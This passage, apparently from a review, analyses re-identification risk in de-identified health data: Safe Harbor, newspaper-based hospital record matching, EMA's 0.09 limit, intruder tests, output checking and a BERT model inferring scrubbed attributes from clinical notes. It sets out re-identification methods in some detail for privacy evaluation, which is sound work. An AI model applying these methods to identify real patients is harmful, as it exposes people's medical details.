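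Calculations for whole populations agree with this result. *Evaluating re-identification risks with respect to the HIPAA privacy rule* (Benitez and Malin, 2010) estimates the risk from an attacker who already has everybody's personal details. Under Safe Harbor, between 0.01% and 0.25% of a state's residents would be unique, compared with between 10% and 60% in a limited data set, a HIPAA category that keeps full dates and ZIP codes but requires the recipient to sign an agreement. With real voter lists, the risk fell further in many states, and in some it was zero. The cost of each identification ranged from nothing to $17,000.

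These reassuring figures all concern an attacker who relies on basic facts such as age, sex and place. Sweeney objects that the government's test only repeated her attack on the governor's records, using data from which Safe Harbor had removed the details that made the attack work. The drafters had written the date and ZIP rules with that attack in mind, so it was likely to fail. In Health Data Management's *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards*, Sweeney said that any unique combination of details found in both a named and an unnamed dataset is enough to identify someone, even if the details aren't demographic.

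Her criticism of the review is less accurate. She writes that El Emam and colleagues dismissed 11 of the 14 attacks as demonstrations without real verification, but the review attributes 11 attacks to researchers and separately reports that 11 had verified matches.

Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025), in *What is the patient re-identification risk*, a paper on clinical free text, still cite the single test as the only attack on health data that met a recognized standard. According to *Twenty Years of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Safe Harbor Provision*, HHS considered setting a maximum risk, such as 1%, but decided it was too early to be so precise. Some researchers have since used the risk left by Safe Harbor as an informal benchmark for the accepted level in other data. But an expert who adopts the 0.04% mentioned earlier as a limit leaves most of a typical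 hospital record out of the calculation.

### Hospital stays in the news

Researchers have published few attacks on patient data since then. Behre, Kesztyüs and colleagues (2026), in *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data*, searched for them up to November 2024 and found so few that they had to include other kinds of personal data. They list seven details that make a medical record especially vulnerable: length of stay, treating physician, diagnosis, sex, admission date, birth date and ZIP code. Safe Harbor allows the first four to stay in full.

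Sweeney's attack on hospital data from Washington State used several of these details. The state charged $50 for a file of all 648,384 hospital stays in 2011. The state had removed names and addresses but kept each patient's five-digit ZIP code, age in years and months, hospital, month of discharge, length of stay and diagnoses. HIPAA does not apply to states when they collect and sell such data.

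Sweeney searched a newspaper archive for stories about people in hospital and found 81 who had stayed in the state's hospitals, most of them after road accidents or assaults. The stories usually gave a name, age, town, hospital and date. A public-records service supplied the exact birth date and ZIP code. Subtracting the length of stay from the month of discharge gave a range of possible admission dates, and the type of accident suggested certain diagnosis codes. A program then looked for records that fit and accepted a match only if exactly one did.

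Sweeney's study found exactly one matching record for 35 of the 81 people, or 43%. Another 21 matched two or more records, and 25 matched none. Sweeney also gave five difficult cases to a temporary worker with no training in computing, statistics or medicine, who solved all of them in two days by finding missing details online.

According to the abstract, a third party verified every match, but the article describes a smaller check. A reporter chose 14 of the 35 people, reached eight by telephone, and confirmed that all eight matches were correct. This is good evidence that the method works, but a method that was right only 70% of the time would still get all eight right about once in 17 attempts.

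The attack revealed information that the newspapers had not reported. Ten of the 35 records mentioned things like venereal disease, drug dependency or alcohol use, even though most of these patients had been in road accidents. The state responded by restricting the detailed file to applicants who pass a review.

In *Risks to Patient Privacy* (2018), Yoo, Thaler and colleagues repeated the attack in Maine and Vermont, where the public files had less precise ages. They also made stricter versions of both files to imitate Safe Harbor.

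| State data | People named in the news | Matched to one record | Matched in the stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, hospital stays, 2011 | 81 | 35 (43%) | Not tested |
| Maine, hospital stays, 2010 | 244 | 69 (28%) | 8 (3%) |
| Vermont, emergency visits, 2011 | 47 | 16 (34%) | 5 (11%) |

These results are less certain than Washington's. Yoo and colleagues contacted no patients and assumed that their matches were as accurate as Sweeney's. The stages they describe for the Maine attack produce 61 matches, not 69. Their stricter Maine file kept codes for seven towns with more than 20,000 people. Safe Harbor prohibits town codes regardless of population, so the figure for data that met Safe Harbor might be lower than eight.

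In Maine, 54% of the records had a unique combination of age, sex, town, hospital and quarter of the year. In Vermont, which grouped ages and ZIP codes, fewer than 2% did. A risk estimate based on those columns would have been much lower for Vermont's file, yet the attackers matched a larger share of people there. Using basic facts alone, they narrowed only two of the 47 Vermonters down to one record, but adding diagnoses and other details of the visit raised the number to 16. Yoo and colleagues add that Vermont's file covered every emergency visit, so a person in the news was more likely to be in it.

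All of these percentages are for people whose accidents were in the newspapers, so they don't measure the risk for an average patient. But an employer or a relative may know the same things about a patient that a reporter would print.

### Fifty homes in California

*Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data* (Sweeney, Yoo and colleagues, 2017) tested the Safe Harbor list on a small but very detailed dataset. In 2006, environmental scientists had measured pollutants in 50 Californian homes and interviewed a resident of each. The survey table had 256 columns, on subjects ranging from the number of bedrooms to pesticide use. HIPAA did not apply to this study, and the scientists never published the table, but they wanted to know whether Safe Harbor would make it safe to share. They split into a team of scorers, who knew who the participants were, and a team of attackers, who had to work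 from the redacted data.

The table contained no ZIP codes, so the attackers first had to work out where each home was. Earlier articles about the study named three communities: Bolinas, a rural town, and Atchison Village and Liberty Village, two neighborhoods of Richmond. The articles also reported different outdoor levels of fluoranthene, an air pollutant, in Bolinas and Richmond. Using those levels and the published summaries of participants, the attackers correctly separated the ten Bolinas records from the 40 Richmond ones. Liberty Village consisted of rented homes and Atchison Village was a housing cooperative, so the attackers could use the home ownership column to sort most of the Richmond records by neighborhood.

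The attackers then paid $35 for the Atchison Village tax register, which listed the rooms and floor area of the village's 450 homes. A commercial data broker supplied the names of people who had lived there in 2006. The attackers matched homes by layout, and residents by birth year, sex, ethnicity and move-in period.

They proposed 11 names for the 32 participants in Atchison Village, and the scorers confirmed eight, or 25% of these participants, compared with 0.013% in the government's test. They found the names using only kinds of information that Safe Harbor allows.

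The circumstances favored the attackers. They already knew which few hundred homes to consider, and they had practiced twice before the final version of the attack. A hospital's patients come from a much larger area, where many more people have similar records. The attackers also had difficulty using the same method in the other communities. In Liberty Village the homes were too similar and the tenants moved too often, and for Bolinas the attackers had only property data from ten years later.

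In another version of the table, which gave birth years in ranges of 10 or 20 years, the attackers uniquely and correctly identified only one person in Atchison Village. This result is the most useful for comparing the two approaches because Safe Harbor's list does not require the change, but an expert who tested the table would have had a reason to make it. A hospital that had run the experiment on its own patients would also have had a reason, because of the actual-knowledge condition.

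### Other large releases

The most prominent attack outside North America targeted a much larger government release. In 2016 Australia's health department published decades of medical billing records for about a tenth of the population, with coded numbers in place of identities. Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2017) found in *Health Data in an Open World* that a few ordinary facts about a person often isolated a single record, and they could name some patients using only public information. Since the file was a sample, a record that was unique in it might still have matched someone left out. This is similar to Barth-Jones's objection about incomplete lists, and the researchers answered it by using a related dataset to show that some of their matches were very likely correct.

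Codes can also reintroduce a risk that a rule list has removed. Organizations that want to link their records on the same patient often replace the name and other details with a scrambled token. *Re-identification risk for common privacy preserving patient matching strategies* simulates what happens when a recipient gets these tokens along with sex, year of birth and three-digit ZIP code. Those three demographic fields posed little risk by themselves and were the same in each test, but the share of people identified ranged from zero to 45% depending on how the token was made, in samples of 25 million people from the voter lists of Florida, North Carolina and Ohio.

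### How far the attacks discredit de-identification

Legal scholars have drawn opposite conclusions from this evidence. According to Sweeney, Paul Ohm believes that useful data can never be anonymous when so much other information is available, while Jane Yakowitz believes that critics have exaggerated the attacks. Sweeney rejects both positions because each makes better protection seem pointless. Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* argues that another of her attacks, on volunteers in a genome project, does not discredit de-identification. That attack used birth dates, ZIP codes and sex, so it did not test Safe Harbor either.

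Barth-Jones fears that exaggerated warnings about re-identification will lead to deaths by depriving medical researchers of data, but he still wants the law changed. He proposes penalties for unauthorized re-identification, annual reviews of experts' decisions, and a Safe Harbor list that HHS updates when new sources of names appear. Updating the list would help if, say, a complete register of home sales became public. It would do little to protect a patient whose accident was reported in a newspaper, because the identifying detail in such stories is different for each patient.

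Attackers most often identified people in data that met neither HIPAA standard, partly because of what data they could obtain. According to Sweeney, 33 states shared or sold hospital data, and only three of them protected it as well as HIPAA requires. Safe Harbor protected people well when the attacker had little more than age, sex and place to work with. It protected them poorly in Atchison Village, where the table described people's homes in detail and public registers described the same homes.

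The evidence does not show that risk judgments do better than rule lists, because almost nobody has attacked data released under a risk judgment. The nearest case is the UK census sample, where few matches were confirmed. The attacks do show that an expert has to consider more than birth year, sex and ZIP code. An expert who assessed the Californian table on those three fields alone would have approved it, and it also met the requirements of the rule list.

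## Numerical risk limits for trial reports and research results

HIPAA requires an expert to find that the risk of identification is "very small" but lets the expert decide what that means. Drug regulators in Europe and Canada recommend a limit of 0.09 and describe how to calculate the risk. They need a limit because they publish long documents about the patients in clinical trials.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates medicines for the European Union. Under its Policy 0070, it publishes the clinical reports that companies submit when they apply to sell a drug. Health Canada runs a similar program. The reports are mostly summary tables, but they also contain narratives of what happened to individual participants who had adverse events. A narrative can include a person's age, sex, country, medical history and treatment, much like the description of the organ builder. According to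 EMA's *Clinical Data Publication (CDP)* (2025), since May 2025 the policy has covered all initial applications for new medicines and major extensions of a drug's approved uses, but not generics.

### Calculating the risk

The company that submits the report has to anonymize it. The 2018 version of EMA's *External guidance on the implementation of the European Medicines Agency policy* recommends starting with a list of the direct and indirect identifiers. The company removes the direct ones, though it may replace patient numbers with new codes instead. It decides which details can identify someone using essentially the same three principles as the HHS guidance. The company then considers who might attack the data, measures the risk, changes the data if the risk is above the limit, and documents these steps for the regulator.

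To measure the risk, the company groups matching participants as in k-anonymity, and each member of a group of f people has a risk of 1/f. Suppose that a trial has 20 participants and that age and country are the only indirect identifiers:

| Age | Country | Participants | Risk for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–69 | Spain | 11 | 0.09 |
| 70–79 | Spain | 4 | 0.25 |
| 60–69 | Portugal | 3 | 0.33 |
| 70–79 | Portugal | 1 | 1 |
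| 80–89 | Portugal | 1 | 1 |

The maximum risk is the highest figure in the last column, which is 1. For the average risk, the company adds up the risks of all 20 people and divides by 20. Each group of f people contributes f × 1/f = 1 to that sum, so the average is the number of groups divided by the number of people, which is 5/20, or 0.25.

The average describes an attacker who is equally likely to target any participant. But someone who wants to embarrass a company by showing that an attack is possible will choose the easiest target, here one of the two people with a risk of 1. EMA therefore recommends the maximum for documents that it publishes. The company can lower it by making the identifiers less precise, which merges groups:

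| Change | Group sizes | Maximum risk | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11, 4, 3, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Replace both countries with "Southern Europe" | 14, 5, 1 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Also combine ages 70–89 | 14, 6 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Also combine ages 60–69 with the rest | 20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Only the last version meets the limit, and its readers can no longer see whether older participants reacted differently. Merging just the four small groups would not have been enough, because they have nine members in total and 1/9 is 0.11. The company could instead stop merging at groups of 14 and 6 and remove the individual details of the six older people.

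Dates need different treatment, because researchers have to know how long after a dose a reaction began. EMA suggests moving all of one participant's dates by the same random number of days, which preserves the intervals. Each participant should have a different shift, so that someone who works out one person's shift can't use it to recover everyone else's dates.

The limit would have changed the expert's decision about the organ builder. The shortened passage fitted seven or eight men, so the risk was 1 divided by 7.5, or 0.13, and the passage would fail. Without the man's age, it would fit 30 people and pass with a risk of 0.03.

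Meeting the limit does not prevent attribute disclosure. A group of 12 matching drivers who all have kidney failure would pass, with a risk of 0.08. Two stricter versions of k-anonymity, l-diversity and t-closeness, require sensitive values to vary within each group. EMA is reluctant to recommend them for trial reports because they limit what readers can infer, and the reports are published so that readers can draw inferences about a drug.

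### When access is restricted

A company can also share trial data only with named researchers who sign a contract. It can then allow for the possibility that nobody attacks the data at all:

P(identification) = P(attempt) × P(identification | attempt)

For a public document, a cautious company sets the first factor, the chance of an attempt, to 1. In other cases, it may judge that the contract and security measures reduce this chance to 0.2. If it also uses the average risk of 0.25, because any participant might be the target, the original table of 20 people has a risk of 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, which meets the limit of 0.09 without any changes.

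But the two participants in groups of one have no protection if somebody attacks. Some practitioners therefore allow the average to be used only if every group has at least three members, and this table would fail that test. The 0.2 chance of an attempted attack is also much harder to check than the group sizes, because it depends on an opinion about the recipients' motives, skills and security. An expert who thought it was 0.4 would calculate a total risk of 0.10 and reject the same table.

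Restricted data can expose someone even without a deliberate attack. *Advancing data science in drug development through an innovative computational framework* describes a system for sharing trial data under the 0.09 limit and models three kinds of attack, the first of which is deliberate. Such calculations usually also cover a researcher who recognizes an acquaintance by chance and a security breach that exposes the data to strangers.

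### Where 0.09 comes from

The limit is a convention. EMA, which calls it conservative, based it on a report by the US Institute of Medicine and on precedents for publishing health data, not on the harm that identification causes or the success rates of real attacks. The precedents include minimum group sizes, such as the one used by the US agency that runs Medicare. That agency does not publish table cells that describe between one and ten people, so the smallest group it allows is 11. The risk for a group of 11 is 1/11, or 0.0909, which rounds to 0.09. Read literally, a limit of 0.09 requires 12 people, because 0.0909 is slightly above 0.09.

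The EMA lets a company use a different limit if the company justifies it. A public number is useful even if it is somewhat arbitrary. Unlike HIPAA's requirement that risk be "very small," it prevents a company from quietly relaxing its standard for a difficult report and lets outsiders compare reports.

For years, though, most companies rated the risk as high, medium or low, which EMA permitted, instead of calculating it. EMA's *Analysis of clinical reports published in the context of Policy 0070* covered an early group of 29 submissions, excluding generics and drugs for rare diseases. Companies used ratings in 26 of them and a calculation in only two. In 28 of the 29, companies used only redaction, which usually removes more scientific information than making details less precise does.

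The regulators have since pushed companies toward numbers. EMA's *Anonymisation Report Form Instructions* (2024), which also apply to Health Canada, state a preference for calculated risks and require companies to justify using ratings instead. Companies must enter the risk before anonymization, the target risk and the risk that remains. The form is now mandatory, according to EMA's *Summary of changes* (2025) to its guidance.

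### How two experts can disagree

Even with a fixed limit, the result depends on who the calculation includes. On the form, the company chooses a reference population, which can be the participants in one trial, everyone in similar trials, or all similar patients in a region. The participant aged 80–89 in Portugal has no match in the trial, so her risk is 1. If similar trials enrolled 24 others like her, a company that counts all 25 gets a risk of 1/25, or 0.04, and can publish her age and country unchanged.

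The larger reference population is a fair choice if the attacker does not know which trial the participant joined. It is the wrong choice if the attacker is the son who drove her to the clinic, or anyone who read her posts about taking part. Health Canada's *Public Release of Clinical Information* requires companies to state and justify the reference population and to describe the attacks they considered plausible. The regulators do not prescribe one answer, but readers can find the company's assumption and dispute it.

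Experts may also choose different indirect identifiers. *Advancing data science* distinguishes details that a stranger can find in public registers, such as birth date and postal code, from those that an acquaintance knows, which also include medical history and important events. Suppose that one of the 20 participants broke a hip during the trial. An expert who considers only public registers leaves the final table as one group of 20, while one who also considers what neighbors know splits it into groups of 19 and 1, which returns the maximum risk to 1. EMA generally expects companies to keep the names of adverse events because readers need them to judge a drug's safety, so the experts disagree about some of the most useful information in the report.

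Having two analysts classify the details independently can reduce such differences. They measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance. If kappa is above 0.8, they resolve the remaining differences themselves. Otherwise, a larger group decides. This makes the choice less dependent on one person, but two analysts who agree may both have overlooked a newspaper story.

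Behre and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of no standard method that measured re-identification risk comprehensively. They proposed a scoring system that includes attackers' motivation, skills and resources. The organization that holds the data assigns those scores, so two organizations could reach different totals for the same data.

### An attempt to identify 500 trial participants

A direct way to check a calculated risk is to ask someone to try to identify people in the document. UK regulators and statisticians call this a motivated-intruder test. The intruder is determined and can use public sources but has no specialized knowledge. *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report* (Branson, Good and colleagues, 2020) describes the first such test of a trial report that met the 0.09 limit.

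The report concerned nepafenac, an eye drop, in people with diabetes who had undergone cataract surgery. The attackers focused on the 500 participants in the United States, where public information about people is easiest to find. Privacy Analytics, which El Emam founded, had anonymized the report. Its software searched the text for identifiers, and two people independently marked a sample of pages to measure recall, the share of identifiers the software found. The company's risk estimate combined this recall with the group sizes, since any identifier the software misses stays in the published text. The company removed details or made them less precise until the upper end of the estimate's 95% confidence interval was at most 0.09.

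A separate firm, Good Research, then tried to identify the participants. It looked at death records, social media, voter lists, hospital discharge data and other published reports of adverse events. It also considered freedom-of-information requests and recruiting the participants again. It did not buy any commercial data. After 145 hours, it had six suspected matches, or about 24 hours of work for each.

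| Source | Suspected matches | Confidence on a scale of 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Death records | 4 | 1, 1, 1 and 2 |
| Facebook | 1 | 2 |
| Reddit | 1 | 1 |

A score of 1 means confidence below 20%, and a score of 2 means confidence between 20% and 39%. If those percentages are accurate, the expected number of correct matches is at most 4 × 0.19 + 2 × 0.39, or about 1.5 people out of 500. Branson and colleagues conclude that nobody could reasonably have identified a participant with these methods.

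However, nobody checked the six matches. The drug company had only coded records, and checking would have meant going back to the clinics years after the trial. Branson and colleagues also collected earlier studies, in which about 23% of suspected matches proved correct. That average includes Sweeney's Washington State study, where 8 of 35 matches were confirmed and nobody checked the other 27, but it mistakenly counts those 27 as wrong. Excluding them raises the average only to 26%.

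The overall rate is an average over 500 people, and it hides a greater risk to the participants who died. Only five had died, and the attackers found a possible name for four of them. All four names may be wrong, but a death puts a person's age and date of death into public records, often with an obituary. No other event in this trial exposed participants in the same way.

It is also hard to tell from this result whether 0.09 is the right limit. If all 500 people had been at the limit and the attackers had known every indirect identifier, the expected number of correct matches would have been about 45. The actual number may have been much lower because the calculation was cautious or because the attackers knew much less than it assumed. The test did not compare the report with a version redacted according to a rule list, so it does not show which approach protects better. Branson and colleagues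 warn against applying the result to rare diseases, to reports with only a high, medium or low rating, or to less experienced anonymizers. The authors included employees of the drug company and the anonymizing firm, but the attackers were independent of both.

An attack probably takes less time now than it did in 2020. Much of those 145 hours went into searching social media and death records, and in Li's 2026 experiment with scientists' interviews, language models with web search did similar work. Branson and colleagues recommend that companies repeat such tests regularly. EMA expects companies to follow new techniques and reassess the risk of future reports, but a company cannot recall every downloaded copy of an earlier report.

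### Attackers outside the calculation

The fraction 1/f gives the risk from an attacker who guesses once. *Evaluating the risk of patient re-identification from adverse drug event reports* (El Emam, Dankar and colleagues, 2013) considers a more persistent attacker in a simulation that matched Canadian drug-reaction records to obituaries. With 12 candidates, an attacker who checks only one has a 0.08 probability of finding the right person, which is within the limit. An attacker who can telephone all 12 families and gets honest answers finds the right person every time.

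The calculation also covers only the information that someone thought to include. *Data privacy protection in scientific publications* describes a pharmaceutical company's review of its journal articles. In several cases, the article and the trial report published by a regulator might each have met the risk limit on their own, but the risk of identifying a participant rose when the reviewers combined details from the two.

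EMA asks companies to consider four kinds of attacker: an organization that could profit from the names, a journalist interested in one participant, an academic or activist who wants to discredit the release, and someone who happens to read about an acquaintance. The organ builder's cousin is in the last group. But if a company lists the cousin as a possible attacker and doesn't include what the cousin knows among the indirect identifiers, the cousin has no effect on the calculated risk.

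Both regulators prohibit users from trying to identify participants. Health Canada's terms of use also require users to report any other information they know of that could reasonably lead to identification. These terms may deter a researcher with a reputation to lose, but they don't prevent someone from recognizing a participant by accident.

European data protection authorities are also reconsidering when data count as anonymous. In July 2026 their joint board, the EDPB, adopted draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, which are open for public consultation.

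### Checking results before they leave a secure facility

A published trial report has to protect participants by itself, because anyone can read it. Secure research facilities let approved researchers analyze far more detailed records, but only on the facility's computers and without downloading anything. Staff inspect each table, graph or statistical model before releasing it, a step known as output checking.

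UK facilities organize their protections under the "Five Safes": safe projects, people, settings, data and outputs. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* concludes that the risk from clinical notes in such facilities is very low once software has removed the identifiers. That conclusion depends partly on the facilities' other protections, so it would not apply to the same notes on a public website or in a public model's training data.

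In *Principles- versus rules-based output statistical disclosure control in remote access environments* (2015), Felix Ritchie and Mark Elliot, British specialists in statistical confidentiality, compared two ways of checking outputs. In rules-based checking, the facility sets fixed conditions, such as at least ten people in every table cell, and releases any output that meets them. In principles-based checking, the same conditions are a starting point. A researcher can ask for an exception by explaining why a result is safe and why it matters, and the checker can refuse a result even if it meets every condition.

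A table can meet a fixed minimum cell count and still reveal sensitive data about individuals. For example, one researcher might publish a table in which 13 of 50 patients aged 60 or over have depression, and a colleague might publish one in which 12 of 49 patients aged 60–89 have it. Every cell in both tables describes at least ten people, but subtracting one table from the other shows that the only patient aged 90 or over had depression. Another table might show that all 12 patients from one village tested positive for an infection, which also meets the minimum but reveals every patient's result.

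The same minimum also blocks harmless results. A national study of 5,000 people might report that three left because they disliked the taste of a medicine. Outsiders are unlikely to know who complained, and they could learn nothing else about those three people from the number. A rules-based checker would still have to withhold the number. Raising the minimum would block more tables, both dangerous and harmless, and still would not prevent subtraction.

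Ritchie and Elliot favor the principles-based approach, a risk judgment that uses a rule list to decide which results need more human attention. A tired or inexperienced checker may accept a poor argument, and two checkers may treat the same table differently. The approach also requires trained staff and researchers who understand why a result could identify someone. Its supporters reply that most results pass the standard conditions, so staff have more time for the unusual ones. Staff can also record the reason for each exception and show it to the next checker.

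Even a principles-based checker has difficulty catching disclosures that come from subtracting one table from another, because the second table may come from a different researcher months after the first. To notice the problem, the checker has to know what the facility has already released.

In 2023, a team led from the University of the West of England developed SACRO (Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs), which provides versions of common statistical commands that run the standard checks as the researcher works. If a table has a cell below the minimum, the software flags it, and the researcher can redesign the table, suppress the cell or request an exception. The software applies the rules consistently, but a human checker reviews the result, the flag and the researcher's explanation and decides whether an exception is justified.

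### Trained models as research results

Researchers increasingly want to take trained machine-learning models out of the facility, but a minimum cell count does not apply directly to a model. Some models contain patient records. A nearest-neighbor model, for instance, predicts by finding the most similar past cases, so it has to store them, and anyone who receives the model's file also receives those records.

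Other models reveal individuals less directly. A decision tree uses a series of questions to sort patients into final groups, called leaves, and predicts the typical outcome for each leaf. If only one patient in the training data was a woman over 90 with a particular heart defect, the tree may have a leaf for her alone, which discloses her outcome.

SACRO's machine-learning branch, SACRO-ML, treats such a model as a result that staff must test before release. It examines the researcher's training settings, such as the minimum number of patients in a leaf, which works much like a minimum cell count. It also examines the finished model, for example to see whether it has so many adjustable values relative to the number of patients that it could have fitted individuals. These checks are quick and resemble rules.

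The software then attacks the model. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to determine whether a person's record was in the training data. The tester collects the model's predictions for some records used in training and some that were not, then trains a second model to tell the two sets apart, usually by the first model's greater confidence on training records. This attack has failed if the second model does no better than chance on new examples, but a much better result means that the first model's predictions differ enough for training patients to expose them. SACRO-ML also simulates attribute inference, in which the attacker knows most of a person's record and uses the model to guess a missing value.

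Membership in a training set can be sensitive by itself. If everyone in the training data attended an HIV clinic, showing that a man's record was in the data reveals that he was a patient. A membership test does not require the model to state his name or diagnosis, so an output filter that looks for either would find nothing to block.

The choice between maximum and average risk also matters for these attacks. An attack that is right 52% of the time across all patients, barely better than a coin toss, may still be right almost every time about a few unusual ones. A checker therefore needs to look at the most exposed records as well as the overall score. The facility also has to decide what success rate is too high, and there is no accepted equivalent of the 0.09 limit for these attacks.

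A failed attack shows only that this attack did not work with the knowledge and computing power the tester gave it. The checker can try stronger attacks, ask for a simpler model, or keep the model inside the facility and let outsiders send it questions. Keeping the model inside protects its file, but staff or software must check the answers, including what someone could learn by comparing them.

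## Scrubbed clinical notes and a language model trained to re-identify them

An expert who assesses a table can see which columns an outsider might match with other sources, but a doctor's note has no columns. According to *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, experts can calculate the risk for structured data but not for notes, because the number of revealing facts varies and is unknown until someone reads the notes or software turns them into a table. One note might mention that the patient lives on the 14th floor of a public housing block with a broken lift, and another that the patient left prison on a certain date. None of the six attacks on health data in the 2011 review involved clinical text.

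In February 2026, four New York University researchers published *Paradox of De-identification* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test on notes from their own hospital system, NYU Langone. They used standard software to remove the Safe Harbor identifiers, then trained a language model to infer some of the missing facts. They conclude that Safe Harbor no longer protects clinical notes adequately, which is a broader conclusion than their experiment supports.

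### How the remaining text carries identity

Jiang and colleagues start from a causal diagram in which a patient's identity, including home and occupation, influences three kinds of content in a note: sensitive details such as birth date and ZIP code, medical facts such as diagnoses, and details they call non-sensitive, such as hobbies. Scrubbing removes only the sensitive details. The remaining content still correlates with what was removed because all three kinds depend on who the patient is, so someone who has learned the correlations can infer a probable ZIP code from a diagnosis or a hobby.

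One example is a note about a patient who is pregnant and loves dressage, with the birth date and ZIP code masked. The pregnancy shows that the patient is a woman of childbearing age, and dressage, an expensive equestrian sport, suggests a wealthy neighborhood.

Common illnesses can also be informative because patients differ so much from one area to another. Among the hospital's patients, the average age in a ZIP code ranged from about 26 to 84, and the share with public insurance from about 6% to 88%. (The researchers added random noise to these figures to protect patients, so the extremes are approximate.)

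Jiang and colleagues call this a paradox. Researchers want the notes for their medical content, but that content reveals identity, so no useful note can be perfectly anonymous. This is a good argument against promising zero risk, but HHS does not promise that for either of its methods. The diagram does not show how strong the correlations are. A diagnosis of asthma may make one part of the city slightly more likely than another, while the organ builder's trade and triplets fit hardly anyone else. Only measurement can show where a typical note falls between these extremes.

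### Six predictions from each note

The researchers collected 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients and scrubbed them with Philter, an open-source tool from the University of California, San Francisco, that uses rules and dictionaries. They then trained a separate copy of BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, to predict each of six attributes. BERT is very small by current standards, and the researchers started from a version trained only on general text, not clinical notes. They used 80% of the patients for training, 10% to choose the best version of each model, and the remaining 10%, about 17,000 people, for testing.

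| Attribute | Possible values | Does Safe Harbor allow it to stay? |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 | Yes |
| Home area | 6 (five New York boroughs or elsewhere) | No |
| Year of the note | 10 | Yes |
| Month of the note | 12 | No |
| Income level of the ZIP code | 2 | Yes, but not the ZIP code itself |
| Public or private insurance | 2 | Yes, but not the plan number |

The models did better than random guessing on all six attributes, even when trained on only 1,000 notes. They identified a patient's sex with more than 99.7% accuracy. This is the study's most striking percentage but not its most important, because Safe Harbor lets a hospital state a patient's sex, and a single "she" can reveal it.

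The borough results are more informative, since Safe Harbor requires hospitals to remove the borough. The researchers measured them by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. Suppose that we pick one patient from Brooklyn and one from elsewhere at random. The AUC for Brooklyn is the probability that the model gives the Brooklyn patient the higher Brooklyn score. A coin toss would achieve 50% and a perfect model 100%. The study reports a weighted average over the six areas:

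| What the model read | AUC |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 58.57% |
| Scrubbed note | 78.35% |
| Original note with identifiers | 82.78% |

Scrubbing lowered the AUC by only 4.43 points, and Jiang and colleagues infer that most of the re-identification risk comes from content that people consider safe to share. But these figures measure how well a model can guess a borough, not how well it can identify a person. An original note may contain the patient's name, so the gap between original and scrubbed notes is far larger for identity. The 82.78% is also surprisingly low, because a model that could read a home address in every note should place almost everyone in the correct borough. Either many of the notes had no address or the model failed to use it, so scrubbing could remove little that helped the model guess the borough.

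The diagnosis-only figure shows a real but weak connection. It is the clearest evidence for the causal argument because a diagnosis contains no address or date that Philter could have overlooked. The researchers attribute the rise from 58.57% to 78.35% mainly to non-sensitive content, but some of it may come from listed items that Philter failed to remove, such as the name of a Brooklyn neighborhood. They do not report how many it missed. Moore, Ranisau and colleagues ran Philter on six other collections in *Pyclipse, a library for deidentification of free-text clinical notes* (2023) and found that it caught between 48% and 90% of the names.

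### From six predictions to one patient

To identify someone, the simulated attacker looks up the predictions in a database of named patients. For each attribute, the attacker keeps one or more of the likeliest values, for example Brooklyn and Queens, then finds everyone who fits and picks one person at random. The probability of success is

P(identification) = P(the patient is in the group) × 1/(size of the group)

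Keeping more values makes the group more likely to include the right patient, but also makes it larger. For example, if the group included the patient 10% of the time and had 30 members, the risk would be 0.10/30, or 0.33%. The researchers tried all 5,760 combinations of how many values to keep (2 × 6 × 10 × 12 × 2 × 2), and the highest risk was 0.34%. For an attacker who ignored the note and guessed the most common values, the risk was at most 0.0091%, about 37 times lower.

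The baseline also indicates how long the attacker's list was. Someone who ignores the note and picks m people at random from a list of N has an m/N chance of including the right patient and then a 1/m chance of choosing that patient from the group, so the risk is 1/N whatever the group's size. That is 0.006% for the 17,000 test patients, roughly the reported baseline, but would be 0.0006% for all 170,283 patients, so the attacker seems to have searched only the test patients. With a list ten times as long and a similar mix of people, each group would be ten times as large, and the risk would fall from 0.34% to about 0.03%. The model would still do about 37 times better than the baseline, so that ratio depends less on the list's length than the 0.34% does.

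### What the 0.34% shows

A risk of 0.34% means about one correct guess in 294, and the attacker cannot tell which guess is correct. The result shows that a small model can automatically extract information about identity from scrubbed notes, without anyone choosing a famous patient or reading the news. It does not show that an outsider could put the right names on a hospital's notes.

Several assumptions made the attack easier than it would be in practice. The attacker had a complete list of the patients, including when each patient's note was written and what kind of insurance they had. Voter lists contain neither fact, though a hospital employee or an insurer might know both. The attacker also had thousands of notes from the same hospital with the correct answers attached. The 0.34% comes from the best of thousands of settings, and a real attacker would have to find that setting in advance.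 The researchers calculated the chance that the group included the patient by multiplying the success rates of six predictions, which is exact only if errors in one are unrelated to errors in the others.

Other choices made the attack weaker. A larger model might predict more accurately, and an attacker could use social media to choose within the group. The six attributes are also coarse, allowing 5,760 combinations for the whole city, whereas sex and full date of birth allow about 58,000 within a single ZIP code, assuming 80 years of birthdays. Most importantly, the attack discards the most revealing details. It would use the organ builder's story to guess his sex, borough and insurance, then ignore the organs and the triplets when searching for him. A person or a model with web search would start with those two facts, much as the models in Wen and Li's experiment used a role and a project.

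For these reasons, Jiang and colleagues describe their figure as a conservative lower bound. The bound applies only to an attacker who already has the patient list and the training notes. A stranger with neither might do worse, while the organ builder's cousin could identify the organ builder without a model.

The researchers also apply the 0.34% rate to larger groups. They estimate that about 170 patients are identifiable in MIMIC-IV, a widely used collection of records from a Boston hospital, and more than 800,000 among the 278 million Americans who live in cities. The second estimate does not follow, because the rate depends on how many people the attacker has to search. If the attacker had to search 278 million people instead of 17,000, the groups of people matching the same six facts would be thousands of times larger.

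Comparisons with the rates from attacks on tables are equally unreliable. The 0.013% from the US government's test counts confirmed matches made with an incomplete list of names, while NYU's 0.34% is a calculated chance of success for an attacker who has a complete list and makes a guess for every note. The ratio between them, about 26, therefore doesn't measure how much riskier notes are than tables. The 43% from Washington State covers only people in the news.

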